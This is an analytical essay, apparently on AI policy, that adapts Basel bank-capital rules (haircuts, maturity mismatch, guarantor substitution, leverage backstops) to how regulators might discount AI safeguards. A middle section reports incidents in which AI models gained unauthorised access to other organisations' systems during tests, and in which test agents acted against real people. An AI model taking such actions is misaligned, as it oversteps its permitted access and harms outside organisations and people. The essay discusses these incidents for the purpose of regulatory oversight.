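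To set *w*, a regulator would need to know how often safeguards fail completely and how long they stay broken. Developers could supply some of this from their own logs. If a filter stopped working for one month in every year, *w* would be 8.3% and the remaining risk would be 42. If it stopped for eleven months of a three-year deployment, *w* would be 31% and the remaining risk would be 56. Anthropic's classifier gap shows that a long lapse is possible, but a regulator can't estimate a rate from one case, and a gap in one classifier doesn't necessarily leave a model unprotected.

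These figures are a reason for a regulator to vary *w* with how quickly the developer can detect and repair a failure. A developer that tests its filters every day and can suspend a model within hours should face a lower charge than one that would learn of a failure only from news reports.

A charge of 15 requires a bank to hold capital, which absorbs part of the loss when the protection fails. A charge on an AI model creates no such buffer, so it is useful only if it triggers a duty, such as keeping staff ready to withdraw the model.

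### Evidence that expires

Safeguards don't have a maturity date, but the evidence for them goes out of date. A regulator could therefore treat the period for which test results remain valid as the maturity of the protection, and the planned life of the model as the maturity of the exposure. Suppose the evidence is good for one year and the developer will run the model for three. Without the w factor, the Basel maturity formula gives:

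- Share of the credit that counts: (1 − 0.25) / (3 − 0.25) = 27.3%
- Credit: 63 × 27.3% = 17.2
- Remaining risk: 100 − 17.2 = 82.8

This adjustment has a larger effect than the haircut and the w factor together. It also depends on how long a safeguard test stays valid, which no study has shown. A year is probably generous when capabilities change over weeks or quarters. But Basel gives no credit for mismatched protection with an original term of less than one year, so a safeguard whose evidence lasted only six months would get no credit. The regulator would have to rescale the formula from years to months.

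The formula may also be too harsh on a hosted model. A bank can't call in a four-year loan just because its guarantee ends two years early, so it has to prepare for two years without cover. The developer of a hosted model can switch it off on the day the evidence expires. If the regulator could enforce this, the model would run only while the evidence was valid, and full credit would be reasonable until it expired. The discount is better suited to a developer that could not realistically withdraw its model because customers depend on it so heavily.

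Released weights are the opposite case, because copies of the model may circulate forever. Basel caps the exposure's maturity at five years, which would still allow 15.8% of the credit and leave a remaining risk of 90. A regulator should remove that cap for released weights, because users can strip out the protection and the developer can't restore it. Without the cap, the credit shrinks towards zero as the exposure period gets longer.

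Rival models also limit the value of a safeguard. AISI found that two recent models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Once people can get the same help from an unprotected model, the safeguard on a hosted one prevents less harm. In the formula from Clymer and colleagues, *p*0 rises, so the hosted model adds less risk with or without its safeguard. The regulator would have to lower both the 100 and the 90, not just mark down the safeguard.

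### Increases after incidents

The Basel rules double a bank's holding period after repeated margin disputes, which multiplies the haircut by √2. An AI regulator could likewise raise the haircut after safeguards fail in use. Applying the same multiplier would raise the 30% haircut to 42.4% and the remaining risk from 37 to 48.2. Doubling the haircut instead would raise the remaining risk to 64.

The rule needs a complete record of incidents, but companies can miss some of their own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of them. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while preparing transcripts for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts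 and found no others as serious.

Penalising every incident found would discourage that kind of search. The regulator could count an incident from the day the developer reports it and impose a much larger increase if an outsider finds it first. It would also have to identify which safeguard failed. These models ran without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's released models, so the incidents are evidence about the isolation of the test environment, not about those safeguards.

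All four tests came from the same outside partner, and a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Basel's increase applies only to the group of trades in which the disputes arose. An AI version should apply to every developer that uses the same supplier or component, until each has checked for the same fault.

For severe harms, even one incident may be too many, and a larger haircut afterwards would come too late. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter response. After agents in one of its own tests acted against real people, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing only after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests. This kind of pause lasts until someone has fixed the fault, whereas Basel's doubling ends after two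 quarters even if nothing has improved.

The increase would have to be in law or regulation to be automatic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic's latest safety policy drops its commitments to slow or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. That may be a fair reason for a company to revise its policy, but an increase that the developer can cancel after an incident would offer little protection.

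### Relying on a third party's standing

Under substitution, a loan with a good guarantor takes the guarantor's risk weight. The AI equivalent would be to lower a model's assessed risk because a respected evaluator approved its safeguards. If a top-rated evaluator's approval carried a weight of 20%, as a well-rated bank's guarantee does, the example's risk would fall from 100 to 20 regardless of the test results.

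This is the weakest of the designs. A guarantor earns its low risk weight by promising to pay, and it loses money if the borrower fails. An evaluator that misjudges a safeguard loses some of its reputation but doesn't compensate the people harmed. An insurer would be a closer match to a guarantor, but it would have to price a catastrophe with no loss records, and money would not undo the damage.

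The regulator would also need to know how often the safeguards each evaluator approved later failed. No such record exists, because few reviews have been published and few failures are known. Even an excellent evaluator may be uncertain. In its October assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

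Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges, who quotes the comparison, rejects it partly because METR has too few staff for that job. The comparison also doesn't support substitution, because a supervisor who approves a bank's methods doesn't take on the bank's risk. A regulator could still use an evaluator's standing in a smaller role, as Mehta does with the independence weights. A test by an independent group with full access might get a 20% haircut, and the developer's own test 40%. The remaining risk would be 28 and 46 respectively, and would still depend on what the testers found.

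### Training compute as a backstop

The leverage ratio ignores collateral and guarantees, so it still works when a bank has overestimated them. Training compute could serve as a similar measure for AI, because no safeguard changes it. Developers already have to track it for the European and Californian thresholds, and this design needs less data than any of the others.

If the developer of Mehta's research agent cut it off from almost everything, its reach would approach zero, and so would its effective compute-at-risk. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for very capable models. A backstop that limited compute alone would not depend on judging reach correctly, because the agent's 3 × 10²⁶ operations exceed both legal thresholds however well the developer has isolated it.

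But compute is a crude measure of danger. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can have very different abilities, and a developer with better methods can build a dangerous model below the threshold. The leverage ratio at least measures the sum a bank could lose, whereas compute measures the resources used in training. A backstop based on compute will therefore catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Regulators could add a few tests of dangerous capabilities, run on the model without its safeguards, although test results are slower to obtain and easier to dispute than a compute figure.

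The backstop must also leave room for the discount. If every duty depended on compute alone, developers would have no regulatory reason to improve their safeguards. It would make more sense for compute to trigger a minimum set of duties, such as reporting incidents and protecting the weights, and for the risk remaining after safeguards to determine any further duties.

### What a yes-or-no threshold does to the result

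A slightly larger haircut means a bank must hold slightly more capital, but an AI model is either designated or not. Here, a model is designated if its remaining risk is above the threshold. The table shows the invented model under two thresholds, which are also invented.

| Calculation | Remaining risk | Threshold of 40 | Threshold of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured reduction, no discount | 10 | Not designated | Not designated |
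| 30% haircut | 37 | Not designated | Not designated |
| Haircut and w factor | 46.5 | Designated | Not designated |
| Haircut and expiry | 82.8 | Designated | Designated |
| No credit for the safeguard | 100 | Designated | Designated |

At a threshold of 40, the w factor alone decides whether the model is designated. A small increase in the haircut would also decide it, since any haircut above 33.3% leaves a remaining risk of more than 40. A regulator that chose 35% instead of 30% would designate the model, and no evidence now available could show which figure was right.

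The threshold also weakens the incentive to improve. At a threshold of 50, a developer with a remaining risk of 46.5 gains nothing from a better filter, and one at 82.8 gains nothing from a modest improvement. The second developer would do better to argue that its tests stay valid for longer. With the same haircut and no w factor, it would escape designation if the regulator accepted about 2.4 years instead of one.

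Bands would reduce these problems. Suppose the regulator required outside tests every year for a remaining risk below 40, every six months between 40 and 70, and every three months above 70. An error of a few points would then usually leave the testing schedule unchanged, and at worst would move the model by one band. Developers would still have some incentive to game the score near a boundary, but they would gain less by doing so.

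### The objection of false precision

Critics can fairly say that these calculations turn guesses into numbers that look like measurements. The 90 comes from a test that may have been too easy, the 30% has no data behind it, and the 0.15 comes from a proposal that the Basel Committee could not support with data either. A regulator that sees a remaining risk of "46.5" might then relax when it shouldn't. Mehta likewise concedes that the framework could amount to estimates built on other estimates and give false assurance.

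Mehta replies that the measures are meant for regulators to test and correct in pilot exercises, and are not yet ready for use. Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but advise caution when the answer depends heavily on the model's details. They also warn against choosing a cautious value for every input, because repeated false alarms would burden developers for no benefit.

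A stronger reply is that a regulator who refuses to choose a number still applies one implicitly. Ignoring safeguards amounts to a 100% haircut, and accepting a developer's assurance in full amounts to a haircut of zero. Phrases such as "likely to be mitigated" are too vague to replace a number, because one reader can take them to mean 60% and another 95%. An explicit figure at least lets critics see which assumption to attack.

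That reply justifies doing the calculation, but not relying on its exact result. In the invented example, the remaining risk ranges from 37 to 100, depending on which defensible choices are made. A regulator could publish that range along with the assumption that matters most, which here is how long the evidence lasts. It could then ask the developer for better evidence on that point before granting more credit.
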